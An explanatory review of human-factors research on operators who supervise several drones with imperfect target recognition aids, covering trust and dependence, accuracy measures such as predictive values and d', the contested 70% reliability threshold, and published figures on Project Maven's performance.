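# Imperfect target recognition aids and the operators who supervise several drones with them

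## What a target recognition aid does and what its operator must do

A target recognition aid is software that examines images from a sensor and marks the objects it classes as targets, leaving the decision about them to a person. Its main military use is with uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones), whose cameras can produce more imagery than one person can study. In the 2000s a single UAV still needed several operators, as Cummings and Mitchell noted in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) describes the US Air Force's goal of reversing that ratio, so that one operator manages several vehicles on complex missions. In this arrangement, the aid examines the images first, and the operator accepts, rejects or checks each mark.

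Since at least the 1990s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have run experiments to test whether that human check catches the aid's errors. Nearly all of these experiments took place in simulators.

### One operator, four vehicles

An operator supervising four UAVs has a map that shows the vehicles, their routes and the areas they must avoid, and changes a route when a new threat appears. Commanders send questions through a chat box, and another window lists the health of each vehicle. Meanwhile, a queue fills with images in which an aid has boxed possible targets, and the operator has to judge those too. This example draws on two simulators, one that Cummings and Mitchell built and one that Wohleber et al. (2019) used in *Vigilance and Automation* to study operators over two-hour sessions.

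The list does not include flying the aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell describe UAV control as a set of nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft in the air, the next follows the route, and the outermost manages sensors, weapons and the mission. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, and a person who must steer one aircraft has little attention left for three others. Software therefore has to handle the innermost loop entirely. The operator is left with supervisory control, which Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, divide into planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the outcome.

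In the simulator of Wohleber et al., a UAV passes a location on its route and photographs terrain with two to seven tanks on it. The aid puts red boxes around the tanks it classes as hostile and recommends either "Authorize" or "Do Not Authorize" for a weapon strike. A new row then appears in the queue. The operator clicks on the row to open the picture and has to judge whether the boxed tanks are enemy tanks. Friendly and enemy tanks differ only slightly, in their dimensions and gun barrel length. The operator then confirms the recommendation or clicks the other option.

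The operator must do all of this within 20 seconds, including any time in the queue. An operator who first spends 12 seconds on a message has eight left for the tanks. The picture the aid worked from is the *raw data*, and *verification* means inspecting it before accepting or rejecting the aid's recommendation.

### The aid's four possible outcomes

An object in view may or may not be a target, and the aid may or may not mark it, so there are four possible outcomes. Carretta and colleagues built simulated videos in which all four are easy to count. Each video showed 250 parked vehicles, including ten targets, which were sport-utility vehicles with the tailgate open. The researchers compared two versions of an aid that drew the corners of a square around suspected targets.

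| Outcome | Meaning | Better aid | Poorer aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | The aid marks a target | 9 | 6 |
| Miss | The aid leaves a target unmarked | 1 | 4 |
| False alarm | The aid marks something else | 2 | 5 |
| Correct rejection | The aid leaves something else unmarked | 238 | 235 |

Both aids put 11 marks into a five-minute video, so the operator could not tell them apart by the number of marks. Nine of the better aid's marks were right, compared with six of the poorer aid's, though these proportions also depend on how common targets are. The designer partly controls the balance between misses and false alarms by setting a threshold, the strength of evidence at which the aid raises an alert. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

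The operator still has to decide what to do in each of these cases. A red box on a friendly tank does harm only if the operator confirms it, and the operator can still find an enemy tank that has no box by looking at the rest of the picture.

### What the aid hands over, and who has the last word

The corners in Carretta and colleagues' videos only draw the operator's eye to a vehicle, and the operator still has to recognise the open tailgate. A red box that stands for "enemy tank" is a classification. An aid that displays "Authorize" has already classified the target and is recommending an action. Most of this literature sorts such functions using the framework in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The framework divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and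 software can take over any of these stages to varying degrees. The consequences of an error depend on the stage. A misplaced corner wastes a glance, while a wrong "Authorize", once confirmed, sends a weapon at a friendly tank.

Designers must also choose what the automation does if the operator does nothing. Under *management by consent*, which Wohleber et al. used, the automation needs the operator's explicit approval before it acts. Under *management by exception*, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. The most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulator used management by exception. Up to 30 seconds before a UAV armed or fired a weapon, a box appeared beside that vehicle's timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing, and the operator could use it to stop the action.

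If an operator is busy with a message, a system that requires consent holds the strike, while one that manages by exception goes ahead because nobody has vetoed it. Chen and colleagues report a survey in which airline pilots mostly preferred consent, but preferred exception under time pressure and high workload, when a person has the least time to use a veto.

### Compliance, reliance, misuse and disuse

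Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two ways of responding to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting on an alert as if it were true. *Reliance* is treating the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is there, and so not looking. The operator with four UAVs complies by confirming a red box without studying the tank inside it, and relies on the aid by ignoring the tanks that have no box. *Dependence* covers both, but researchers distinguish them because false alarms and misses can affect them differently.

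Terms vary between papers, which makes the papers harder to compare. In some, "reliance" means any use of automation, including switching on an autopilot.

Whether dependence is good or bad depends on whether the aid is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined *misuse* as overreliance on automation and *disuse* as its neglect or underuse, and these are the usual terms for the two failures. For a target recognition aid, misuse means accepting wrong advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, note that operators often do both.

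The same dependence score can reflect good or poor judgment about when to trust the aid. Wohleber et al. measured dependence as the share of recommendations that the participant confirmed, and one of their aids gave correct recommendations 86.7% of the time. A participant who confirmed everything would score 100% on dependence and be right in 86.7% of cases. An ideal participant would confirm the 86.7% that were correct and overrule the rest. A participant who overruled just as many recommendations, but only correct ones, would have the same dependence score as the ideal participant and be right 73.4% of the time. A dependence figure therefore means little without an accuracy figure, which Wohleber et al. also recorded.

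### Trust is an attitude

Asking operators whether they trust an aid does not reliably show whether they depend on it, because trust is an attitude and dependence is behaviour. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In their account, beliefs about the aid shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or may confirm a recommendation with eight seconds left despite doubting the aid.

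People's trust ratings correlate only weakly with their dependence on automation. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between the two and found a weighted average of r = .15, so differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. Individual correlations ran from -.23 to .71. The average is rough because it combines compliance, reliance and simply switching the automation on, and because the .71 comes from a study of six people. But the two entries with the most participants, 360 each, are .30 and .09, so the weak average is probably not due to the small studies.

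These correlations compare one person with another. Experiments can instead vary the aid's reliability, the share of its judgments that are correct, and measure how trust and dependence change. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed such experiments and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Anyone who inferred behaviour from the ratings would therefore overestimate how much operators' behaviour had changed.

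In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 US Army aviators four simultaneous tasks and automation that could take over any of them. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link, and this automation performed tasks, whereas a target recognition aid only marks objects. The aviators were more likely to follow prompts to engage the automation when they rated their workload higher.

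Operators may also under-use an aid they trust. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which 84% of participants tended to under-use an aid, apparently to keep control of the decision, even though they knew it detected targets better than they did. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, an experiment with 88 participants, proposes that trust should matter only when the operator has a salient choice and depending on the aid carries some risk. An evaluation of a real station therefore needs both a questionnaire, to show what operators think of the aid, and a record of their actions, which alone shows whether they check it.

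### Workload

*Task load* is the set of demands on the operator, such as the number of vehicles or the rate at which messages arrive. *Workload* is the share of the operator's mental capacity that those demands take up. Patton points out that performance alone is a poor guide to workload, because an operator with spare capacity can absorb extra demands without making more errors. This is one reason experimenters also ask operators about their workload. The most common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), has people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance.

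### The usual experiment

In most of the experiments, participants use a simulator to look for targets or monitor something with the help of an aid, while a second task takes some of their attention. The aid is usually scripted. The experimenters decide in advance which alerts will be wrong, so they know the true answer in every case and can give different groups aids that make different errors. Often one group works without an aid, to show how well people do alone.

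In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), for example, thirty-nine student pilots each flew a simulated UAV to a series of command targets and reported what they saw. Along the way they searched the camera image for small camouflaged targets and watched gauges for system failures, of which there were ten. One group had no aid, and a second had an auditory alert that never erred. The third group's alert produced three false alarms and one miss, and the fourth group's produced three misses and one false alarm. The experimenters counted both as 60% reliable. They told the pilots whether the aid was perfect and which kind of error to expect, but not how often it erred.

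The experimenters recorded accuracy and response time on each task and tracked the pilots' eyes. Gaze gives fairly direct evidence of compliance and reliance. The time between an alert and the pilot's first look at the gauges reflects compliance, and the share of time spent looking at the gauges when there is no alert shows how much the pilot relies on the alert system.

This experiment used one UAV and an aid that monitored gauges, as did much of the founding work on false alarms and misses. Both features limit how far the results apply to an operator who judges tanks that an aid has boxed in images from four UAVs, mainly because the raw data differ. When workload was low, every group in the study by Wickens and colleagues detected 100% of the failures, including the group without an aid, so a pilot who looked at the gauges could generally see what was wrong. An operator who looks closely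 at a tank may still not know whose it is. The gauge studies are therefore better evidence about when people look than about what they conclude after looking.

The participants are another limit. Wohleber et al. used four UAVs and a target recognition aid, but their 131 participants were psychology undergraduates. Similar experiments continue, though not all involve targets. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) varies an aid's errors in a simulated drone task where the goal is to avoid collisions.

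## How to measure an aid's accuracy

Reliability is a poor guide when targets are rare. In Carretta and colleagues' videos of 250 parked vehicles, the better aid judged 247 correctly (98.8% reliability) and the poorer aid 241 (96.4%). Software that never marked anything would have scored 96%, because 240 of the vehicles were not targets. An operator would notice a much larger difference between the aids in how many of their marks were right.

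### Five measures from four counts

When the aid draws a red box around an object, the operator needs to know how likely the object is to be a target. Reliability doesn't give this probability, because it also counts the many objects that the aid correctly left unmarked. The useful measures all come from four counts: hits (H), misses (M), false alarms (FA) and correct rejections (CR). *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people respond to such aids, works through an example with 100 events, 40 of them real signals.

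| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Schuler's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Share of targets that the aid marks | H / (H + M) | 32 / 40 = 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | Share of non-targets that the aid marks | FA / (FA + CR) | 24 / 60 = 0.40 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Probability of a target, given a mark | H / (H + FA) | 32 / 56 = 0.57 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Probability of no target, given no mark | CR / (CR + M) | 36 / 44 = 0.82 |
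| Reliability | Share of all judgments that are correct | (H + CR) / (H + M + FA + CR) | 68 / 100 = 0.68 |

An evaluator must know whether a target was present to calculate an aid's hit rate and false-alarm rate. The operator knows only whether the aid raised an alert. The operator's decision therefore depends on the positive predictive value (PPV), the proportion of alerts that are correct, when complying with an alert, and on the negative predictive value (NPV), the proportion of silences that are correct, when relying on silence.

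The term "false-alarm rate" causes confusion, because people also use it for the share of alerts that are false, which is 1 − PPV. In Schuler's example the two are close, at 0.40 and 0.43, but they can differ widely.

### The base rate

To get from the hit rate and false-alarm rate to the predictive values, one also needs the base rate, the share of inspected objects that really are targets. With hit rate *h*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, Bayes' theorem gives:

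PPV = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

NPV = (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) / ((1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*)*b*)

Suppose an aid has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and it inspects 1,000 objects.

| Base rate | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | PPV | NPV | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
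| 1% | 9 | 1 | 99 | 891 | 0.08 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

The aid and its reliability are the same in every row. But at a base rate of 1%, an operator who confirmed every mark would be wrong about 11 of every 12 marked objects, while one who ignored every unmarked object would be wrong about 1 in 892. To raise the PPV to 0.90 again without lowering the hit rate, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.1%.

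Manzey and colleagues used this effect in experiments that Schuler describes. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm whose quality and threshold never changed. The experimenters changed only how often something was wrong with the plant, which moved the PPV from 0.10 to 0.90 and the NPV from 0.98 to 0.41. Those values imply base rates of roughly 5% and 80%.

Real hazards are usually rare, but experimenters make them more common in the laboratory. An aid that participants trust in a simulator could therefore have a much lower PPV in a search over open country, even if it detects targets equally well in both places.

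### Sensitivity and the threshold

Because the threshold moves the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together, neither shows on its own how good a detector is. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates the detector's quality from its threshold. Imagine that the software gives every object a score for how much it looks like a tank. The scores of tanks form one bell curve, the scores of everything else form another, and the two overlap. The aid marks whatever scores above the threshold. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

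d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the aid with rates of 0.90 and 0.10, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so d' is 2.56. A detector with a d' of 0 does no better than chance. Schuler's example has a d' of about 1.1, as did the alarm in the chemical plant. The formula assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide, which may not be true of real image software.

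A designer can produce very different aids with the same d' of 2.56 by changing the threshold. With a stricter threshold that marks only 1% of non-targets, the aid would find 59% of targets, and at a base rate of 1% its PPV would rise from 0.08 to about 0.37. With a looser threshold that catches 99% of targets, the aid would also mark 41% of non-targets, and its PPV would fall to about 0.02. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

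### What "60% reliable" means

Experimenters calculate reliability in different ways. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had students watch a gauge that went out of range in half of 80 trials. One group's aid made only false alarms and another's made only misses, but both were correct on 48 trials, or 60%. Wickens and colleagues gave pilots two "60%" aids that each made four errors against ten failures.

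| "60% reliable" aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, false-alarm-prone | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Dixon and colleagues, miss-prone | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Wickens and colleagues, false-alarm-prone | 9 | 1 | 3 | No count | 0.75 | Unknown |
| Wickens and colleagues, miss-prone | 7 | 3 | 1 | No count | 0.88 | Unknown |

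The false-alarm-prone aid of Dixon and colleagues sounded on 72 of the 80 trials. Without it, a student would have put the chance of a failure at 50%, and an alert raised this only to 56%. When the aid stayed silent, there was never a failure. An alert from the miss-prone aid always meant a failure, but its silence was only weak evidence that there was none. The two aids have the same reliability and the same d' (about 1.4, counting half an error wherever an aid made none), and differ only in their thresholds.

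The two aids are equally reliable only when failures occur on 50% of trials. If failures occurred on 1% of trials, the false-alarm-prone aid would be about 21% reliable and the miss-prone aid about 99%.

The label in the pilots' experiment appears to come from comparing four errors with ten failures. A failure could begin at various points in a flight, so there was no natural way to count the occasions on which the alert correctly stayed silent. Without that count, the NPV and reliability in the usual sense are undefined. Schuler describes another experiment, with ten failures and five added errors, in which the aid was called 67% reliable. That figure fits ten correct alerts out of 15 events. Dividing hits by hits plus errors in the same way gives 69% and 64% for the pilots' two aids.

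Both "60%" experiments found that people detected failures less well with the false-alarm-prone aid, but the two experiments used quite different aids. Anyone who compares such results, or looks for the reliability below which aids do harm, should use the four counts where the papers give them.

### Published figures for fielded systems

Most public information about military image recognition concerns Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to run computer vision over drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how the software now puts yellow boxes around possible targets in live drone or satellite video for people to review. CSIS reports the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. That figure measures speed, not how many of the boxes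 were correct.

Accuracy figures for Maven come without the four counts, and often without a definition of a single judgment. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the project, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first algorithms judged each video frame separately, so their marks flickered on and off and distracted the analysts. If such an algorithm marks a truck in 60 of the 100 frames that show it, its hit rate is 0.60 when counted by frame but 1.00 when counted by truck.

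The difference between hit rate and positive predictive value (PPV) may explain part of the disagreement about Maven's early performance. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% for people, vehicles and buildings, a week into the first combat trials. Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026) reports that more than half of the detections in early use in Somalia were wrong. Both figures could be correct even if they describe the same software. An aid that finds 80% of the vehicles and adds two false marks for every true one has a hit rate of 0.80 and a PPV of 0.33.

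Terrain greatly affects an aid's accuracy. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms had to deal with snow and with tanks unlike those in their training images. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores there fell to between 10% and 30%, and began to recover only after the Americans collected new satellite images and had the algorithms retrained. The software also could not tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off.

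That last failure is the closest evidence these accounts have about decoys, for which they give no accuracy figure. A wreck, like a decoy, looks like a target but isn't worth a missile. However, an enemy designs decoys to fool the sensor and chooses how many to put out, so a false-alarm rate from a test without decoys doesn't predict how well the aid will perform against them.

Manson said a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking on a boat that has only one camera. In 2023 the Americans began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and they have since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognises a Chinese destroyer. Manson said accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be".

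One public comparison with people comes from a 2024 item on the news platform Nordot, which credits Bloomberg. It reports that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or 30% in snow. The comparison is hard to interpret because Manson also told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no human baseline. The 84% may come from one exercise with one set of images. The comparison also dates from 2024 at the latest, and the collapse in the software's performance in Ukraine came after the 2022 invasion, so neither is a good estimate of what the software can do in 2026.

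*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. Nobody can convert this figure into a false-alarm rate, because a square kilometre does not contain a definite number of non-targets. But it can be used to estimate a rough positive predictive value (PPV), the share of the aid's marks that are correct. If there were one tank per square kilometre and the aid found all of them, one mark in 11 would be correct. With one tank per ten square kilometres, one in 101 would be.

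Manson's book also reports successes. In one test, Maven detected a shepherd in less than a second, while an analyst had needed 40 seconds. Such cases are good evidence that an aid can find what people overlook, but they can't be used to estimate its PPV because nobody counted the false marks.

An aid can also correctly mark an object that is not a valid target. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the detection would count as a hit if the software were scored on finding vehicles, but as a false alarm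 if it were scored on finding enemies.

There is no trustworthy public figure for Maven's PPV or NPV in combat. Most of the numbers above come from Manson's interviews or from Bloomberg, Manson's employer, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Shabibi (2026) points out in *Maven's dawn* that the number of American strikes that Maven aided remains classified, so outsiders cannot check the numbers against results either.

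### Errors that cluster

The drops in snow and jungle matter more to an operator than any average. An aid that is right 70% of the time over desert and 30% over jungle averages 66% on a mission that is nine-tenths desert and one-tenth jungle. An operator who expected 66% throughout would trust the aid slightly too little over desert and far too much over jungle.

Clustering also makes looking again, the usual remedy for a missed target, less effective. If an aid misses 30% of tanks at random, it will miss the same tank on three independent looks only 2.7% of the time. If it misses tanks because they are under snow, the second and third looks will probably fail too, even from another drone. An operator with four drones over the same snowfield also gets the errors of all four at once, with no more time to check them.

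The operator is a weaker check on the aid if both struggle in the same conditions. Suppose the aid and the operator each miss 10% of targets. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same target 1% of the time. Now suppose all the misses happen in fog, which covers a fifth of the images, and each misses half the targets there. Each still misses 10% overall, but both miss the same target 5% of the time. An evaluator therefore needs the four counts separately for each kind of terrain and weather, for the aid and for the operator working without it.

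Such counts are hardest to get in the opening days of a war, when operators have seen the fewest of the algorithm's errors. They also matter most then, since in Manson's view that is when an unadjusted algorithm does the most damage. Retraining for Ukraine took time.

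## How accurate an aid must be before it helps

The usual rule in human factors is that an aid should be at least 70% reliable, and that operators would do better without a less reliable one. The figure comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), which collected experiments comparing people who worked with an imperfect aid to people who worked without one.

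### Where the 70% comes from

Wickens and Dixon took 35 data points from 16 studies. In these studies, participants could see the raw data whether or not they had an aid, and those with an aid knew that it could err. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. They gave a few comparisons 2 or −2 because a study had tested several reliability levels and found significant differences between them. They then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77, and reliability explained 41% of the variance in the scores.

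So more reliable aids tended to help more, and below about 70% an aid was more likely to hurt than to help. That is useful to a designer who knows nothing else about the task. But the confidence interval only describes uncertainty about where the average line crosses zero, not how much tasks differ, and the other 59% of the variance suggests they differ a lot. The scoring also loses information, since a large benefit in a small experiment can score 0 while a trivial benefit in a large one scores 1.

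Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They replaced the scores with Cohen's *d*, the difference between aided and unaided performance divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. They dropped several of the original studies, mostly because those studies didn't directly compare aided with unaided work, and added three others, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. The new line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.65, but the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability explained only 24% of the variance, and only 13% without two extreme data points from one visual search experiment.

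Because nine of the 12 studies were also in the original analysis, the agreement between 0.70 and 0.65 is weaker support than two independent estimates would give. Both figures also rest on very few cases in which an aid harmed performance. In the FAA analysis, only two studies had any negative effects, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them, there would be no crossover point. One of the two was the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, in which the false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of 80 trials.

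Some of the comparisons that Rein and colleagues list show how much the task matters:

| Task | Other tasks at the same time | Reliability | Effect of the aid (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge monitoring, false-alarm-prone aid | Yes | 60% | −2.37, −2.23 |
| Gauge monitoring, miss-prone aid | Yes | 60% | −1.01, +0.37 |
| UAV operation | Yes | 64% | −0.78 to −0.42 |
| UAV operation | Yes | 80% | −0.33, −0.02 |
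| Air traffic control, certified controllers | Yes | 67% | +0.07 |
| Artificial visual search | No | 67% | +2.89, +3.23 |
| Combat identification | No | 75% | +0.75 |
| Combat identification | No | 88% | +1.59 |

An 80% reliable aid gave no measurable benefit to people operating a simulated UAV, while a 67% reliable aid helped greatly in a visual search. Supervising four UAVs resembles both tasks, because the operator searches images but also answers messages and changes routes, so neither result can safely be applied to that job.

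### The same software above and below the line

Rein and colleagues wanted a cutoff for judging the Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft come too close. They had simulation results for about 17,000 encounters in Washington's airspace, in each of which two aircraft passed within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. The best version of the software judged 96% of the encounters correctly, far above 70%.

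Most of those encounters would never have worried a controller, and the software got credit for not issuing alerts about them. With that credit, it easily passed the test. When the researchers gave no credit for correct rejections, the best score fell to 19%, and the software failed badly. Improvements had roughly halved its ratio of false alerts to true ones, but the ratio was still about four to one.

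A target recognition aid has the same problem, because someone has to decide whether each rock or farm truck it leaves unmarked counts as a correct rejection. The experiments behind the crossover were also inconsistent about this. Some counted no correct rejections, while in others they made up as much as 95% of all events. One aid in the FAA analysis was 95% reliable even though it caught only 40% of the signals and only 40% of its alerts were right.

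PPV would be easier for an operator to understand, but Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between PPV and benefit, so there is no "70% rule" for PPV to use instead. With only 30 data points from such different tasks, this is weak evidence that PPV doesn't matter.

### Comparing the aid with the unaided operator

Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found that an aid with a reliability of only 0.6, below the supposed crossover, improved performance. Participants looked for military targets in a UAV simulator while the aid searched the same images, and they did a second task at the same time. The targets were very hard to find, which was the main difference from earlier experiments of this kind. A poor aid can help more when people often miss a target even while looking straight at it than when they are monitoring a gauge. An out-of-range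 gauge is obvious to anyone who looks at it, so a poor alarm does little except prompt them to look.

Rein and colleagues warned that an aid with a reliability of 0.80 or 0.90 might worsen the performance of experienced air traffic controllers, who already do well without one. Most of the studies in their analysis tested people with no expertise in the task, so their results probably overstate how much the aids would help professionals.

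An aid can also help despite missing most targets. *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier experiment by de Visser and Parasuraman in which an aid that missed as many as 70% of targets still improved visual search. Monfort and colleagues argue that each correct mark saves some work and that a missing mark doesn't distract the operator. An aid that marks nothing leaves the picture unchanged. This argument assumes that the operator keeps searching the rest of the picture, which people with a mostly accurate aid may not do.

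This evidence suggests that testing the operator alone, the aid alone, and both together on the same images is better than setting a fixed accuracy threshold. The test should also include the operator's other tasks, because an aid can improve performance on one task and worsen it on another. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, four groups had miss-prone alarms that were between 68.75% and 93.75% reliable, and all four monitored better than a group with no alarm. But the group with the least reliable alarm had to put more effort into dividing its attention and did relatively worse on a concurrent task.

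### How good a pair could be

An aid does not have to be better than the operator to be useful. If the two make different mistakes, each has information that the other lacks. Signal detection theory gives the best result that a pair can achieve:

d'team = √(d'human² + d'aid²)

Suppose that the operator, like the aid, gives each object a score, measured in standard deviations, and that the team's score is the sum of the two, each multiplied by a weight *w*. The team's scores for targets and non-targets then differ on average by *w*human × d'human + *w*aid × d'aid, and the combined noise has a standard deviation of √(*w*human² + *w*aid²). The team's d' is the first quantity divided by the second. It is largest when each weight is proportional to that detector's own d', and substituting those weights gives the formula.

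An operator with a d' of 1.5 and an aid with a d' of 2.0 could together reach a d' of √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5. If half the objects are targets and there is no bias towards either answer, the operator alone would be right 77% of the time, the aid alone 84% and the two combined ideally 89%.

An aid just below the 70% crossover could in principle also help an operator who is much more accurate than it is. Under the same conditions, an operator with a d' of 2.0 is right 84% of the time, and an aid with a d' of 1.0 is right 69% of the time. Combined ideally, the pair reaches a d' of 2.24 and is right 87% of the time.

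This gain depends on giving the aid the right weight. For an operator with a d' of 3.0 and an aid with a d' of 1.0, ideal weighting gives a combined d' of 3.16. If the operator weighted both opinions equally, the combined d' would be (3.0 + 1.0)/√2 = 2.83, worse than the operator alone. When the two are closer in ability, equal weighting lowers the combined d' only slightly below the ideal.

The formula also assumes that the aid displays how strong its evidence is and that the detectors' errors are unrelated. A plain red box loses some of the information about strength. Combining two detectors also helps less if fog or snow impairs both. Two detectors with a d' of 2.0 can reach 2.83 together if their errors are independent, but only 2.31 if the noise in their scores has a correlation of 0.5. If they always make the same errors, they stay at 2.0.

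### How far real pairs fall short

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured the gap between real pairs of people and aids and this ideal. Participants looked at squares filled with blue and orange dots, split 52% to 48%, and decided which colour was more common, with and without an aid that had a d' of 3 and was right 93% of the time. They knew the aid's accuracy from the instructions and learned after every trial whether their own answer was correct.

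The aid helped in all three experiments, which had 113 participants in total. The table uses the average hit and false-alarm rates from the first experiment, so the participants' d' values and the ideal are approximate.

| Who decides | d' | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 2.0 | 84% |
| Participant with the aid | 2.6 | 90% |
| Aid alone | 3.0 | 93% |
| Ideal pair | 3.6 | 96% |

Participants would have done better by copying the aid than by also using their own judgment. Across all three experiments, the d' of participants working with the aid was 1.00 below the ideal and 0.29 below what they would have achieved if the better of the two, participant or aid, had decided every time. Comparing them with unaided people would have made the aid look successful, even though participants' judgment made its answers worse.

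When the aid indicated "orange", people needed less evidence to answer "orange" themselves, but they shifted their threshold only about half as far as they should have. In two of the experiments, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence. Participants seem to have made no use of this number, since they did no better than those who saw only the colour. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either.

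Bartlett and McCarley found a rough way for designers to forecast how well a person and an aid will perform together. The pairs' d' was close to what it would have been if people had sided with the aid in 93% of disagreements, matching its average accuracy. People's actual pattern of answers didn't fit that strategy, so it can be used to estimate the result but doesn't explain how people decide. Whether the estimate holds for other tasks and less accurate aids is still unknown.

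People may be better at combining their judgment with another person's than with a machine's. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that teams of a person and an aid with a sensitivity (d') of 3 were substantially less efficient than pairs of people.

Coloured dots are much simpler than tanks, and these participants had no other tasks and no deadline. The aid's errors were also random. A real algorithm may fail for reasons that are obvious to a person, such as marking a tank as a target when its turret is lying beside it, and a human check should help more with errors like that. The experiments do show that a person who knows an aid's accuracy can still give the aid too little weight.

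Recent work with AI models found the opposite error. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested more than 420 people on questions about facts, long documents and deception, on which the AI alone was about 19 percentage points more accurate than people. One form of assistance, showing people the AI's top two answers, made them more accurate when the AI was right but didn't meaningfully help when it was wrong. A related paper, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), found that people's errors became more like the model's when they had assistance. This undermines the formula's assumption of independence, because an operator who sees the aid's answer first is no longer a separate detector. The paper recommends judging a pair by its gain over the better of its two members, a stricter test than comparing it with the unaided person.

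### When the aid is almost always right

As an aid improves, the operator encounters fewer errors and may overlook those that remain. Foroughi and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory studied this in two experiments where participants monitored several automated displays.

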